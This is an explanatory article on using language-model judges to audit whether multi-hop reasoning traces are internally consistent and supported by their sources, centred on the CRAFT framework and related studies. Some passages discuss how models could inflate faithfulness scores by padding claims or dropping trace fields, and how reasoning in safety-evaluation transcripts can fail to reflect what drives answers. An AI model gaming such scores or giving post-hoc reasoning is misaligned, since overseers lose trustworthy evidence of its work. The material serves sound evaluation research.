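# Language models as judges of reasoning faithfulness, using separate yes/no criteria

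## What does it mean for a language model to judge whether reasoning is faithful?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. When answering a question, many LLMs write out steps before the answer or together with it, and these steps form the *reasoning trace*. An *LLM judge* is an LLM prompted to evaluate a model's output in place of a human marker. Here, the judge assesses whether the parts of a trace agree with one another and whether the sources support the trace's claims. It answers several narrow yes/no questions rather than giving a mark out of ten. Each question is a *check*, and the full set of checks on one trace is an *audit*.

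*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this method most clearly. Its framework, CRAFT, trains language models to answer questions using several documents and to write their reasoning as a trace with fixed parts. An LLM judge audits these traces during training and in the final evaluation.

### A two-step question and its documents

CRAFT is a retrieval-augmented generation system. A search component fetches documents that may be relevant to a question, and the model writes its answer with those documents in its input. The harder questions need facts from more than one document.

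Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, take an example from HotpotQA, a collection of about 113,000 questions that people wrote from pairs of Wikipedia articles. The question is what the IFFHS, a body that compiles football statistics, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. One document identifies his father as Peter Schmeichel, and another records that the IFFHS voted Peter Schmeichel the World's Best Goalkeeper that year. Each step from one fact to the next is a *hop*, so this kind of task is called multi-hop question answering. HotpotQA mixes two useful articles like these with eight *distractors*, which are worded similarly to the question but don't help to answer it.

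The intended route is to identify Kasper's father as Peter, then find Peter's title. But only one person in the documents received an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can match the words "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" against the text and copy out "World's Best Goalkeeper" without establishing who Kasper's father is.

The systems of 2019 wrote no reasoning and only marked a stretch of text as the answer, so Jiang and Bansal exposed the shortcut by changing the documents. They added an invented article saying that the IFFHS had voted someone else World's Best Defender. The correct answer to the question stayed the same, but the system changed its answer to "World's Best Defender". Adding such articles across the test questions reduced one baseline's share of exactly correct answers from 42.32% to 26.67%. In a random sample of 50 questions that link two articles in this way, Jiang and Bansal found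 a shortcut in 26. Those systems are long out of date, and their error rates don't carry over to current ones, but any model could use the shortcut because it comes from the question and its documents.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, put the problem in terms of probabilities. If a model performs each hop correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it works through all *k* hops correctly with probability at most *p*^*k*, which shrinks with every hop. If the model can also answer the last hop without the results of the earlier ones, with probability *r*, the length of the chain doesn't affect that shortcut's chance of success. With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 4, full reasoning succeeds at most about 66% of the time, so a shortcut with *r* = 0.7 does better. Ranking models by their answers alone would then favor a model that takes the shortcut over one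 that works through every hop.

To address this problem, Trivedi and colleagues built a dataset, also called MuSiQue, of about 25,000 questions with two to four hops. They chained single-hop questions together and discarded pairs in which a strong trained model could answer the later question with the earlier answer masked. CRAFT uses this dataset, HotpotQA, and one other.

### The right answer for a wrong reason

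Even after filtering removes shortcuts from the questions, a model can still reason incorrectly and reach the right answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from MuSiQue. The question depends on who created *MacGruder and Loud*, an American television series, what that person's nationality is, and what the average income is for people of that nationality. They gave the question to Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters, before any CRAFT training. The model correctly named Aaron Spelling, but then confused him with Lorraine Crosby, who appears in a different document, and concluded that the creator was English. It nevertheless used the income figure for the United States, from a document it had not listed among its sources, and gave the correct answer of $59,039.

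That is the correct answer. If the rest of the trace had followed from its conclusion, it would have included a search for an English income.

*Right answer for a wrong reason* therefore covers at least two different failures, and *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), a study of how reasoning models go wrong on multi-hop questions, has separate categories for them. A trace can reach the right answer with fewer hops than the question requires, all of them true. The Schmeichel shortcut would produce a trace like that. A trace can also have the full number of hops and still reach the right answer even though one or more of them is false, as when the trace wrongly calls Spelling English.

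Answer matching detects neither. In CRAFT, a program extracts the answer from the output, lowercases it, strips punctuation, articles and extra spaces, and compares the result with a list of acceptable answers. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. After CRAFT training, the model went from Spelling to American to the US figure, with a supporting document at each step, and it also answered $59,039. Both traces score 1. No refinement of the matching rule would separate them, because they differ only in text that the rule doesn't take as input.

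In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) collected 10,734 traces from three models with seven to eight billion parameters and reports that 50% to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model, came with flawed reasoning. On HotpotQA, the average was 67.9%. In one of Advani's examples, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is correct, but the model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is actually 16.

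LLM judges produced these percentages by scoring each step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and a trace counted as flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8. A two-step trace with one half-right step is therefore flawed (0.75), while a three-step trace with one half-right step is not (0.83). This means that "flawed" includes many minor errors, and that longer traces can contain more of them without being counted as flawed. The reliability check also appears to compare the three judges with one another, on 500 steps, rather than with people. The models tested were small and are now old. The study supports the claim that small models reach right answers for wrong reasons often enough to make accuracy a poor stand-in for sound reasoning, but it gives no rate for language models in general.

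### Two senses of "faithful"

The research literature uses "faithful", a natural word for a sound trace, to mean two different properties. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes both. In older work on text generation, an output is faithful to the extent that the input supports it. In work on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction.

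To keep these apart:

- *Trace faithfulness* means that the parts of the trace agree with one another and the sources support its claims.
- *Causal faithfulness* means that the trace reflects the process that actually produced the model's answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for citations. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies a document that says it is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have had the answer from training and then found a document that agreed. The output is the same either way, and the document supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call the second kind of citation *post-rationalised*, and up to 57% of citations in their experiments were of this kind. They define a citation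 as faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal influence on it. A reader can check the first two conditions from the text, but testing for causal influence takes experiments on the model or its input.

A trace can be faithful to its sources and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could find "World's Best Goalkeeper" by keyword, then justify it with a flawless two-hop trace through Peter Schmeichel. In principle, a trace can also record the model's reasoning accurately while being unfaithful to its sources. The trace that wrongly called Aaron Spelling English may show exactly how the model got to $59,039. If so, it is causally faithful but should still fail an audit because of that error.

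The audit measures trace faithfulness, which Liu and colleagues describe as an operational property of the trace as written, meaning that it is internally consistent and supported by the documents. They don't claim that the trace recovers the computation inside the model, and they could hardly claim more than they do, because their judge receives only the question, the documents and the trace. Causal faithfulness is harder to establish. Researchers can only approach it through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, describes it as an open validation problem because conclusions can vary with the task and the model. The thesis also warns that a fluent, coherent and persuasive explanation can fail to capture what influenced the output.

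Which property matters depends on what the reader wants from the trace. A reader who wants to verify an answer against its sources needs trace faithfulness, whether "Berlin" came from the document or from memory. But to predict what the model will do when the documents change, the reader needs to know which one the model actually used, as the invented World's Best Defender shows.

### Why use a judge at all

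Some parts of a trace can be checked without a judge. In CRAFT, an ordinary program checks that the trace has the required parts in the required order, scores the answer, and compares the cited documents with those known to be useful. The free text in between is harder to check this way.

The established automatic measures for free text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, score a passage by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference passage. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of LLM judges, that these measures do poorly on open-ended text. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in another survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, list logical coherence among the things they miss. For example, "the creator is American" and "the creator is English" differ by only one word, but that word decides whether the reasoning trace is coherent. Two sound traces may also follow different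 plans and share almost no phrases, so there is no single reference text to compare them with.

People can read such text, but paying them to read all of it would be expensive. One CRAFT training run has 312 updates with 512 new traces each, or about 160,000 traces. At five minutes a trace, reading them would take more than 13,000 hours. The judge takes five to seven seconds per call. To test the judge, Liu and colleagues had two people read 500 traces from a single dataset, and they left the other datasets to future work, citing the cost of expert annotation.

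*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice of using one language model to grade another and was the first to study it systematically. Zheng and colleagues wanted to grade the long answers of chat assistants, which string comparison could not do, and they called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". They had GPT-4, then the strongest model available to them, compare pairs of answers, and they checked its choices against about 3,000 votes by experts and another 3,000 by ordinary users. GPT-4 agreed with the human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Much of the later confidence in LLM judges comes from this result.

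However, this result measures which of two answers GPT-4 preferred, and a reader can prefer an answer without checking its claims. Zheng and colleagues also found systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and a weakness that is more relevant to auditing a trace. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answer had misled it. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6 of 20, and supplying a reference solution reduced them to 3.

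The sample is tiny and the model is three years old, but the direction of the result makes sense, and an audit partly shares the advantage of having a reference solution. The CRAFT judge can use a cited document somewhat like a reference solution when it checks a claim against that document, but it has only the trace when it checks whether the reasoning follows the plan or whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

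## How does the judge check that the parts of a trace agree?

A judge can compare the parts of a trace only if it can tell where one part ends and the next begins. CRAFT therefore has the model write in a fixed format. The full version has four fields, each between an opening and a closing tag:

- The *plan* breaks the question into sub-questions, in order.
- The *cited documents* field lists the numbers of the documents that the model means to rely on.
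- The *reasoning* works through the sub-questions and gives document numbers for its claims.
- The *answer* is a short phrase.

Liu and colleagues print a trace that CRAFT produced for a HotpotQA question about a research project that two creationist organizations ran between 1997 and 2005. The question is which member of the project Kevin Henke criticized most. The plan has two sub-questions, one about which project it was and one about whom Henke criticized most. The model lists documents 2 and 7. In the reasoning, it uses document 2 to identify the project as RATE and document 7 to establish that Henke accused RATE member Russell Humphreys of making errors. The answer field contains "Russell Humphreys".

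### Three links between four fields

Three of the audit's checks test links between these fields, and a fourth compares the claims in the reasoning with the text of the documents. Each check scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

A trace passes the plan check if its reasoning addresses the plan's sub-questions in order. The Henke trace would have failed if its reasoning had jumped straight to Humphreys without identifying the project. Liu and colleagues chose not to check whether the plan itself was good. They argue that training a model to imitate a stronger model's plans tends to make it brittle on unfamiliar questions, so they use no reference plan and count a plan as valid if the reasoning follows it.

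One of their audits shows a drawback of this choice. They asked the untrained Qwen2.5-7B what type of radio station played songs by the group that released the album *Holiday Harmony*. The model's plan had only one sub-question, about who released the album, and nothing about radio stations. The judge still marked the plan check as passed, on the grounds that the plan's steps were present. The model's answer, "Adult Contemporary", was wrong, and the model had inferred it from a document about a different group.

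The citation check compares *E*, the set of documents that the trace lists, with *R*, the set that the reasoning cites. The trace passes if the reasoning cites at least one document and every document it cites is listed (*R* ≠ ∅ and *R* ⊆ *E*). Without the first condition, reasoning with no citations would pass, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

A short program could do this check exactly, because it only compares two sets of numbers. CRAFT already uses a program to read the list of cited documents, and the same program could extract the document numbers from the reasoning. An LLM judge can overlook a citation or misread a number, and would do better than the program only where the reasoning referred to documents loosely, with a phrase such as "the same article".

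The citation check also works in one direction only. A model could list every document in its input and then cite whatever it liked. During training, CRAFT's automatic comparison with the useful documents discourages this. Its score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the listed documents that are useful and recall is the share of the useful documents that the trace lists. For a HotpotQA question, listing all ten documents when only two are useful gives a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so F1 is only 0.33, even though the trace can't fail the citation check as long as it cites something. Outside a benchmark there is usually no record of which documents are useful, and then nothing in the three consistency checks penalizes a padded list.

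The answer check needs a judge more than the other checks do. A trace passes if its answer follows logically from its reasoning, whether or not either is true. The *Holiday Harmony* trace passed because its answer, "Adult Contemporary", followed from what the model had written about the other group. The untrained model's trace about *MacGruder and Loud* failed because its answer about an American income didn't follow from its reasoning about an English creator.

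### From four checks to one score

The *component average* is the share of the applicable checks that a trace passes. If *m* checks apply and *c*ₖ is the result of check *k*, then

component average = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₘ) / *m*.

With all four fields present, *m* is 4 and the possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the question is in which country the designer of the Orrin Bridge was born. Document 1 names the designer as Ingrid Moe. According to document 4, Moe was born in Denmark and trained in Sweden. A sound trace could look like this:

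- Plan: Who designed the Orrin Bridge? In which country was that person born?
- Cited documents: 1, 4
- Reasoning: Ingrid Moe designed the bridge (document 1). Moe was born in Denmark and trained in Sweden (document 4).
- Answer: Denmark

If the answer were "Sweden" and the rest of the trace stayed the same, the reasoning would still follow the plan, cite the right documents and make only true claims, but the answer would no longer follow from the reasoning. The trace would pass three of the four checks and score 0.75. It would also score 0.75 if the answer were "Denmark" but the model had left document 4 off its list, because only the citation check would fail.

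| Check | Sound trace | Answer changed to "Sweden" | Document 4 missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning follows the plan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reasoning cites only listed documents, and at least one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Documents support the claims | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Component average | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Most readers would care much more about the wrong country than the incomplete list. But the average gives every check the same weight, so readers have to look at the individual results to see what went wrong.

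CRAFT uses the component average in training, as the judge's part of the model's reward. An average suits training because the model gets some credit for fixing one broken link even if another is still broken.

For evaluation, Liu and colleagues instead use the judge's *overall verdict*, a single yes or no for the whole trace. The percentage they publish as "Faithfulness" is the share of traces with a yes. No formula derives the verdict from the checks, so in principle the judge could reject a trace that passed every check or accept one that failed a check. In the four audits that Liu and colleagues print, the verdict is yes when all four checks pass and no otherwise. The *Holiday Harmony* trace, for instance, has a component average of 0.50 and a verdict of no. But we can't tell from four hand-picked audits how often the judge departs from that pattern.

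An earlier version of the paper confuses the average pass rate with the share of traces that pass every check. Liu and colleagues took the correct answers of a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that the traces behind them passed the four checks 76.85%, 68.95%, 70.15% and 61.35% of the time. They reported the mean of these rates, 69.33%, as the share of correct answers with fully faithful reasoning. But that share can be at most 61.35%, because a trace that passes every check also passes the hardest one. It could also be far lower. The four failure rates add up to 122.7%, so if the failures were spread out rather than concentrated in the same traces, every trace could have failed at least one check.

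Liu and colleagues also don't print the judge's prompt or say whether the judge answers all the checks in one call or each in a separate call. The earlier version describes a judge that receives the question, the documents and the trace and returns a yes or no for each applicable check, which suggests one call but doesn't confirm it. This matters because a judge that answers everything in one call may see its earlier answers when it produces later ones, so a mistake could carry over.

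The audit of the *MacGruder and Loud* trace, which failed all four checks, shows some signs of this. The recorded reason for the plan failure is that the model concluded "English" after identifying Aaron Spelling. However, the reasoning followed all three steps of the plan in order, so the trace should have passed the plan check if the check is read literally. The wrong nationality also appears in the recorded reasons for the answer check and the check on claims, so one mistake led to three of the four failures.

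The judge's answer to one criterion may have carried over to another, or the judge may have had no better criterion under which to record the error. CRAFT's three consistency checks cover only links between fields, and the jump from Spelling to "English" happens inside the reasoning field.

### Why a shorter trace scores higher

Liu and colleagues made five versions of CRAFT by removing fields from the format. Removing a field also removes the checks that depend on it.

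| Fields in the trace | Checks that apply | Cost of one failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, cited documents, reasoning, answer | Plan, citation, answer, claims | 1/4 |
| Cited documents, reasoning, answer | Citation, answer, claims | 1/3 |
| Plan, reasoning, answer | Plan, answer, claims | 1/3 |
| Reasoning, answer | Answer, claims | 1/2 |
| Answer | None | No audit |

So the component average is on a different scale for each format. A trace with one broken link scores 0.75 in the four-field format and 0.5 in the two-field format.

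The overall verdict has a similar problem, though it is less obvious because the verdict is always a plain yes or no. With all four fields, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B gets a yes on 58.47% of its MuSiQue traces. This Faithfulness figure rises to 68.47% without the list of cited documents, and to 76.53% with only reasoning and answer. Between the last two formats, accuracy falls slightly, from 39.11% to 38.41%, while Faithfulness gains eight points, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model reasons better when it writes less.

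A rough calculation suggests that the number of links could explain most of the difference. Suppose a trace gets a yes only when it passes every applicable check, and it passes each check with the same probability *q*, independently of the others. Two checks apply in the two-field format, so *q*² = 0.7653 and *q* is about 0.875. A trace would then pass four checks with probability *q*⁴, or about 58.6%, and three with probability *q*³, or about 67%. The actual figures are 58.47% and 68.47%.

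The close match is partly luck, because the checks aren't equally hard and failures come in clusters, as they did in the *MacGruder and Loud* audit. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the third dataset that CRAFT uses, the same calculation predicts 80.6% for the format without cited documents, and the actual figure is 84.52%. Still, the calculation shows that a model could gain 18 points of "Faithfulness" from a change of format, with no change in how reliably it gets each link right. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that extra fields give an untrained model more chances to be inconsistent.

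Qwen2.5-7B follows the two-field template correctly in only 62.55% of its MuSiQue traces, against 90.90% for the four-field template. The usual error is a missing closing tag. Since 76.53% of the two-field traces get a yes, the judge must be accepting a fair number with a broken format. That seems reasonable when evaluating reasoning, but in training, a trace with a broken format gets zero for every part of the reward, including the judge's.

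After training, a format with fewer checks doesn't always score higher. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each format, and on MuSiQue the model with a plan but no cited documents scores 84.60%, slightly more than the 83.17% of the model with only reasoning and an answer. Comparing models that write in the same format is still safer, and Liu and colleagues do this in their main results. If every field but the answer is removed, a model can't fail an audit, because the judge has nothing to examine.

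### Checking only the last link

Many models write only reasoning and then an answer, without a plan or a list of documents, but a judge can still check whether the two agree. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, use a single check of this kind on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. An LLM judge identifies the final judgement in the model's reasoning, and the trace passes if that judgement matches the answer. Zhao and colleagues call this "faithfulness" but make clear that they don't mean causal faithfulness.

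Zhao and colleagues' main experiment used five openly available models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs. The questions were simple ones about counting and position. In one condition, they began the model's reasoning with a false statement that pointed to a wrong option, then let the model continue. In their illustrated example, the false statement is about which side of an object faces the camera. The rest of the model's reasoning agrees with this statement, but the model then picks the correct option.

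When a trace reaches the correct answer but its reasoning disagrees with that answer, answer matching would count it as a success, while the consistency check counts it as a failure. Such failures were common among the correct answers. The models that best maintained their accuracy also had the most frequent disagreements between reasoning and answer, even when nobody had tampered with the reasoning, so choosing a model by accuracy would have meant picking one with the least reliable traces.

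Other models followed the false statement to a wrong answer, and their traces pass the check. The check doesn't compare the reasoning with the image, so a trace is consistent even when the model misdescribes the picture, as long as its answer matches the description. In the invented example above, the check would catch the answer "Sweden" if the judge read the reasoning as settling on Denmark. It would miss the error if the model wrote, contrary to the documents, that Moe was born in Sweden and answered accordingly.

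Zhao and colleagues' check is also narrower than CRAFT's answer check. It requires the reasoning to end with the same conclusion as the answer, while CRAFT's check requires the answer to follow from the reasoning before it. In the *MacGruder and Loud* trace, the reasoning ends by citing the American income figure and the answer gives that same figure, so a judge that only compared conclusions would probably pass it. The inconsistency is one step earlier, where the reasoning goes from an English creator to the American income.

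An advantage of the narrow question is that judges usually agree on the answer. Zhao and colleagues gave the same traces to three different LLM judges, and all three gave the same result for 89.2% to 94.2% of the traces, depending on the dataset. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, was between 0.78 and 0.90 for each pair of judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. However, the judges were all models, so they might share the same blind spots. For comparison with human judgement, Zhao and colleagues relied on earlier work about one of the judges and read through some sample results themselves.

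### Sorting the ways that reasoning and answer come apart

Reasoning may plainly mismatch the answer, but it may also be empty padding or raise a serious worry that the answer ignores. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) set out to distinguish these cases in the transcripts of AI safety evaluations, which test whether a model behaves dangerously or deceptively. Evaluators often read the reasoning in these transcripts as evidence of what the model was considering, but it is weak evidence if the reasoning has no connection with the answer.

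Santano counts a transcript as consistent if a reader can draw a line of thought from the reasoning to the answer. Hedging doesn't count against it, and neither does exploring several options before settling on one. An LLM judge works through the possibilities in a fixed order and stops at the first that applies:

1. There is no answer: *not applicable*.
2. The reasoning field contains no real engagement with the question, perhaps only a restatement of it: *absent reasoning*.
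3. The reasoning argues for incompatible things: *contradictory reasoning*.
4. The reasoning is muddled without contradicting itself outright: *apparent confusion*.
5. The reasoning reaches one conclusion and the answer commits to another: *reasoning reversal*.
6. The reasoning raises specific points that the answer ignores: *reasoning abandonment*.
7. The reasoning is too thin to have produced such a specific answer: *perfunctory reasoning*.

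If none of these applies, the judge labels the transcript consistent. Santano fixed the order so that the judge wouldn't default to familiar labels such as reversal when a rarer one fits better. But each transcript gets only one label, so a trace that contradicts itself and also ignores its own conclusion is labeled contradictory, and the results don't record the second fault. CRAFT's separate checks could record both.

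Zhao and colleagues use a single check, which roughly covers the fifth item on this list. The scanner also covers several faults that neither their check nor CRAFT has a specific question for, such as an answer that ignores a worry raised in the reasoning. But it has no counterpart to CRAFT's plan and citation checks, and Santano instructs the judge not to assess whether anything in the transcript is factually correct.

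The judge called between 0% and 26% of transcripts from three models inconsistent, depending on the model and the test. The share was generally higher on multiple-choice questions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 26% when the model was asked what stage of its development a piece of text probably came from, and 1% on open-ended moral questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it was lower on the first test (7%) than on the second (10%). The most common labels overall were absent and perfunctory reasoning. Santano suggests that models treat reasoning as a formality when the answer is a letter.

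Santano acknowledges that Google's interface returns a summary of Gemini's reasoning instead of the full text. This may explain some of the results, because a summary may well look too thin to support the answer. In a printed example from another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the reasoning field is blank, and the judge labeled it absent reasoning with high confidence. The model may not have reasoned, or the interface may not have passed the reasoning on. Either way, there is no reasoning for the answer to be inconsistent with, so it would make more sense to count such cases separately.

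Another printed example looks like a false alarm. Someone asks gpt-oss-120b whether to speed up a drilling operation that might kill living organisms. In its reasoning, the model considers offering some neutral remarks about ethics but decides on a brief refusal, which it then gives. The judge flags this as reasoning abandonment because the neutral remarks are missing from the answer. But considering one option and settling on a shorter one is close to the kind of exploration that Santano's definition allows.

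To measure the judge's errors, Santano built a set of 60 labeled transcripts, making most of the inconsistent ones by editing a particular fault into real transcripts. The best of three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, had an overall precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.71, so nearly all its flags were correct, but it missed more than a quarter of the cases it should have flagged. The weakest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had a recall of 0.39 with the same prompt. Opus recognized 83% of the perfunctory cases and 75% of the reversals, but only half of the confused cases.

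Santano's judge didn't recognize any of the five handmade cases of contradictory reasoning. Santano suspects that the contradictions may have been too subtle, or that the line between coherent and contradictory reasoning is too blurry for a yes/no decision. Five examples are too few to test either explanation. Contradictory reasoning is the same sort of fault as the jump from Spelling to "English", and CRAFT has no separate check for it, so neither method yet has a dependable way to catch it.

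## How does the judge check that claims are supported by the sources?

CRAFT's fourth check tests *claim grounding*, meaning whether each claim is supported by the text of the document cited for it. The judge compares the reasoning with the documents, so it may catch the jump from Aaron Spelling to "English" in the *MacGruder and Loud* example, where one document describes Spelling as American. CRAFT's three consistency checks have no question that covers this jump.

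### From a paragraph of reasoning to a yes or no

The check has four steps:

1. Split the reasoning into claims, each of them a statement that a document could confirm or contradict.
2. Find the document that the trace cites for each claim.
3. Decide whether the text of that document supports the claim.
4. Combine the results into one score.

The sound trace about the invented Orrin Bridge contains three claims. Ingrid Moe designed the bridge (document 1), she was born in Denmark (document 4), and she trained in Sweden (document 4). The documents support all three, so the trace passes. If the model had written that Moe was born in Sweden, still citing document 4, and had answered "Sweden", only the grounding check would fail.

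The judge checks whether the cited document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If document 4 were wrong and Moe had been born in Norway, "Denmark" would still pass. A judge that relied on its own knowledge of a real person could wrongly accept a true claim that is missing from the cited document, or wrongly reject a false claim that the document contains.

To write the last step as a formula, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the cited document supports claim *i* and 0 if it doesn't. For a trace with *n* claims, CRAFT's score is

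grounding = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ,

which is 1 only if every claim has support. The pseudocode that Liu and colleagues give for the judge works in the same way. The judge goes through the claims, and a single unsupported one sets the score to 0.

The judge returns only this one result for the check. The printed audits give a reason in a few words but don't list the claims, so a reader can't see how the judge divided up the reasoning or whether it skipped any of it.

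### The cost of failing a trace for one claim

The case for the strict rule is that a chain of reasoning needs all its links. When a trace gets the creator's nationality wrong, it doesn't help that the income figure is accurate. But the rule also magnifies the judge's own mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a sound claim with probability *e*, independently for each claim. A trace with *n* claims, all of them sound, then fails with probability

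1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of sound claims (*e* = 3%) would fail about 22% of flawless traces with eight claims, since 1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22.

| Claims in the trace, all sound | Chance that the trace fails under the strict rule | Average share of claims that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 97% |
| 2 | 6% | 97% |
| 4 | 11% | 97% |
| 8 | 22% | 97% |
| 16 | 39% | 97% |

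The errors may not be independent. A judge that misreads a document may reject every claim that cites it, which concentrates the errors in fewer traces. In the extreme case, where the judge rejects either all the claims in a sound trace or none of them, the eight-claim trace fails only 3% of the time. No matter how the errors are distributed, it can't fail more than 8 × 3% = 24% of the time, so independence is close to the worst case.

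A human audit of a sample of CRAFT's traces allows a rough estimate of *e* for its judge. The judge failed about 4% of the traces that the human annotators had passed on this check. Liu and colleagues count about 145 tokens per trace (a token is a word or part of a word), so a typical trace probably makes only a few claims. If it makes four, the judge wrongly rejects about 1% of sound claims, and it would wrongly fail a sound eight-claim trace about 8% of the time. The 3% in the table is therefore probably too high for this judge on this kind of trace. For a model that writes pages of reasoning, the strict rule would wrongly fail many sound traces even at 1%.

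The usual alternative is to score the share of claims that have support:

grounding = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*.

RAGAs, an earlier set of metrics for retrieval-augmented generation, scores an answer by the fraction of its claims that the sources support. Langfuse, which makes a tool for monitoring applications built on language models, uses the same score in its guide *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*. The guide takes the claims from the model's answer because many such applications have no separate reasoning trace. If the judge wrongly rejects one of eight supported claims, the score falls to 0.875, whereas it would fall to 0 if every claim had to pass.

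But the share gives every claim the same weight. A trace also scores 0.875 if seven of its claims are sound and the eighth is the false one that decides the answer. A model could also raise its score by padding. A trace with one supported and one unsupported claim scores 0.5, and adding eight true sentences copied from the documents raises the score to 0.9 without fixing the error. Padding can't help under the strict rule, but each extra claim is another one the judge might reject, so that rule favors a model that claims as little as possible.

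Suppose one of a trace's eight claims is false, and the judge rejects 80% of false claims and 3% of sound ones. Under the strict rule, this trace fails about 84% of the time, compared with 22% for a trace with no false claims. Under proportional scoring, it averages 0.87, compared with 0.97. The strict rule makes the difference much easier to see. However, in about 4 of those 84 percentage points, the judge misses the false claim and fails the trace only because it wrongly rejects a sound one.

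CRAFT's judge returns only a strict score, which fails if any claim is unsupported. With all four fields present, one unsupported claim out of eight lowers the component average by 0.25, the same as if all eight were unsupported. Under proportional scoring, one unsupported claim would lower it by about 0.03. If the judge returned a result for every claim, a program could compute both scores.

### Where one claim ends and the next begins

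A judge could count "Moe was born in Denmark and trained in Sweden" as one claim or two. If document 4 placed her training in Norway, the Orrin Bridge trace would have two of its three claims supported with the sentence split, or one of two with it left whole. Its proportional score would be 0.67 or 0.5, depending on a choice unrelated to how well the model reasoned. The strict score would be 0 either way. A perfect judge would give the same strict score however it divided the claims, but a judge that is wrong about 3% of claims would fail the original, sound trace about 6% of the time with two claims and 9% with three.

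Splitting a trace into claims also removes context. "She trained in Sweden" doesn't identify anyone on its own, so the splitter has to add a name, and it can add the wrong one. If it turns the *MacGruder and Loud* trace's claim about the creator's nationality into "Aaron Spelling is English", the documents contradict it. If it writes "Lorraine Crosby is English" instead, the claim is true, and the error is lost before the judge checks the claim.

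In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) uses an LLM to split a response into atomic claims, which are meant to be too small to divide further. The *Supported Faithfulness Score* is then based on checking each claim against the evidence provided. When Shin changed the splitter, the ranking of the experimental conditions stayed the same (Spearman correlation of 1.0).

This is reassuring for comparing systems. It is less informative about single traces, because each condition's score combines many responses, and differences between splitters may cancel out. CRAFT's training uses the judge's result for each trace separately, so splitting a trace differently could change whether it passes.

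Shin used the score to study debates in which several copies of a language model argue about whether a statement is true. Shin tested 16 conditions on 300 scientific claims, then ran a replication on 1,000 claims from another dataset. In one kind of debate, the score fell by 43% while accuracy stayed at 88% of its level without debate, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the decline.

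When the copies decided by majority vote, the score fell to 1.7% of its level without debate. Shin calls this "reasoning elimination", which suggests that the outputs contained hardly any reasoning for the evidence to support, rather than many false claims. Any claim-based score needs a rule for outputs with no claims, because the share of supported claims is then 0/0. The strict rule passes these outputs because there is nothing to reject. CRAFT's citation check would fail such a trace for citing no documents, but the grounding check, read literally, would still pass it.

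Shin also proposes a replacement for debate, in which the models examine the evidence through structured questions, and reports that it recovered 98% of the original score. The metric and the replacement come from the same single-author preprint and both center on the provided evidence, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### Claims from two documents, and claims with no citation

A claim that combines information from two documents is awkward to check. For example, the claim that the IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father the World's Best Goalkeeper needs support from both a document that identifies the father and another that records the vote. CRAFT's pseudocode compares a claim with one document at a time. Taken literally, it would reject this correct claim against each document.

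When a claim combines information from two documents, the judge could read both together, but then it has to perform the same two-hop reasoning it is checking. It could instead split the claim in two and check each half against its own document, but this leaves the step that joins them unchecked.

A claim with no citation is a different problem, because there is no document to compare it with. The loop in CRAFT's pseudocode checks only claims that cite a document on the trace's own list, so it would skip uncited claims and claims that cite an unlisted document. But the line after the loop requires all claims to have support in the retrieved documents, which would include both kinds. In the paper's text, Liu and colleagues describe the check as covering "key claims", which could leave out minor ones. The same trace could pass under one of these readings and fail under another.

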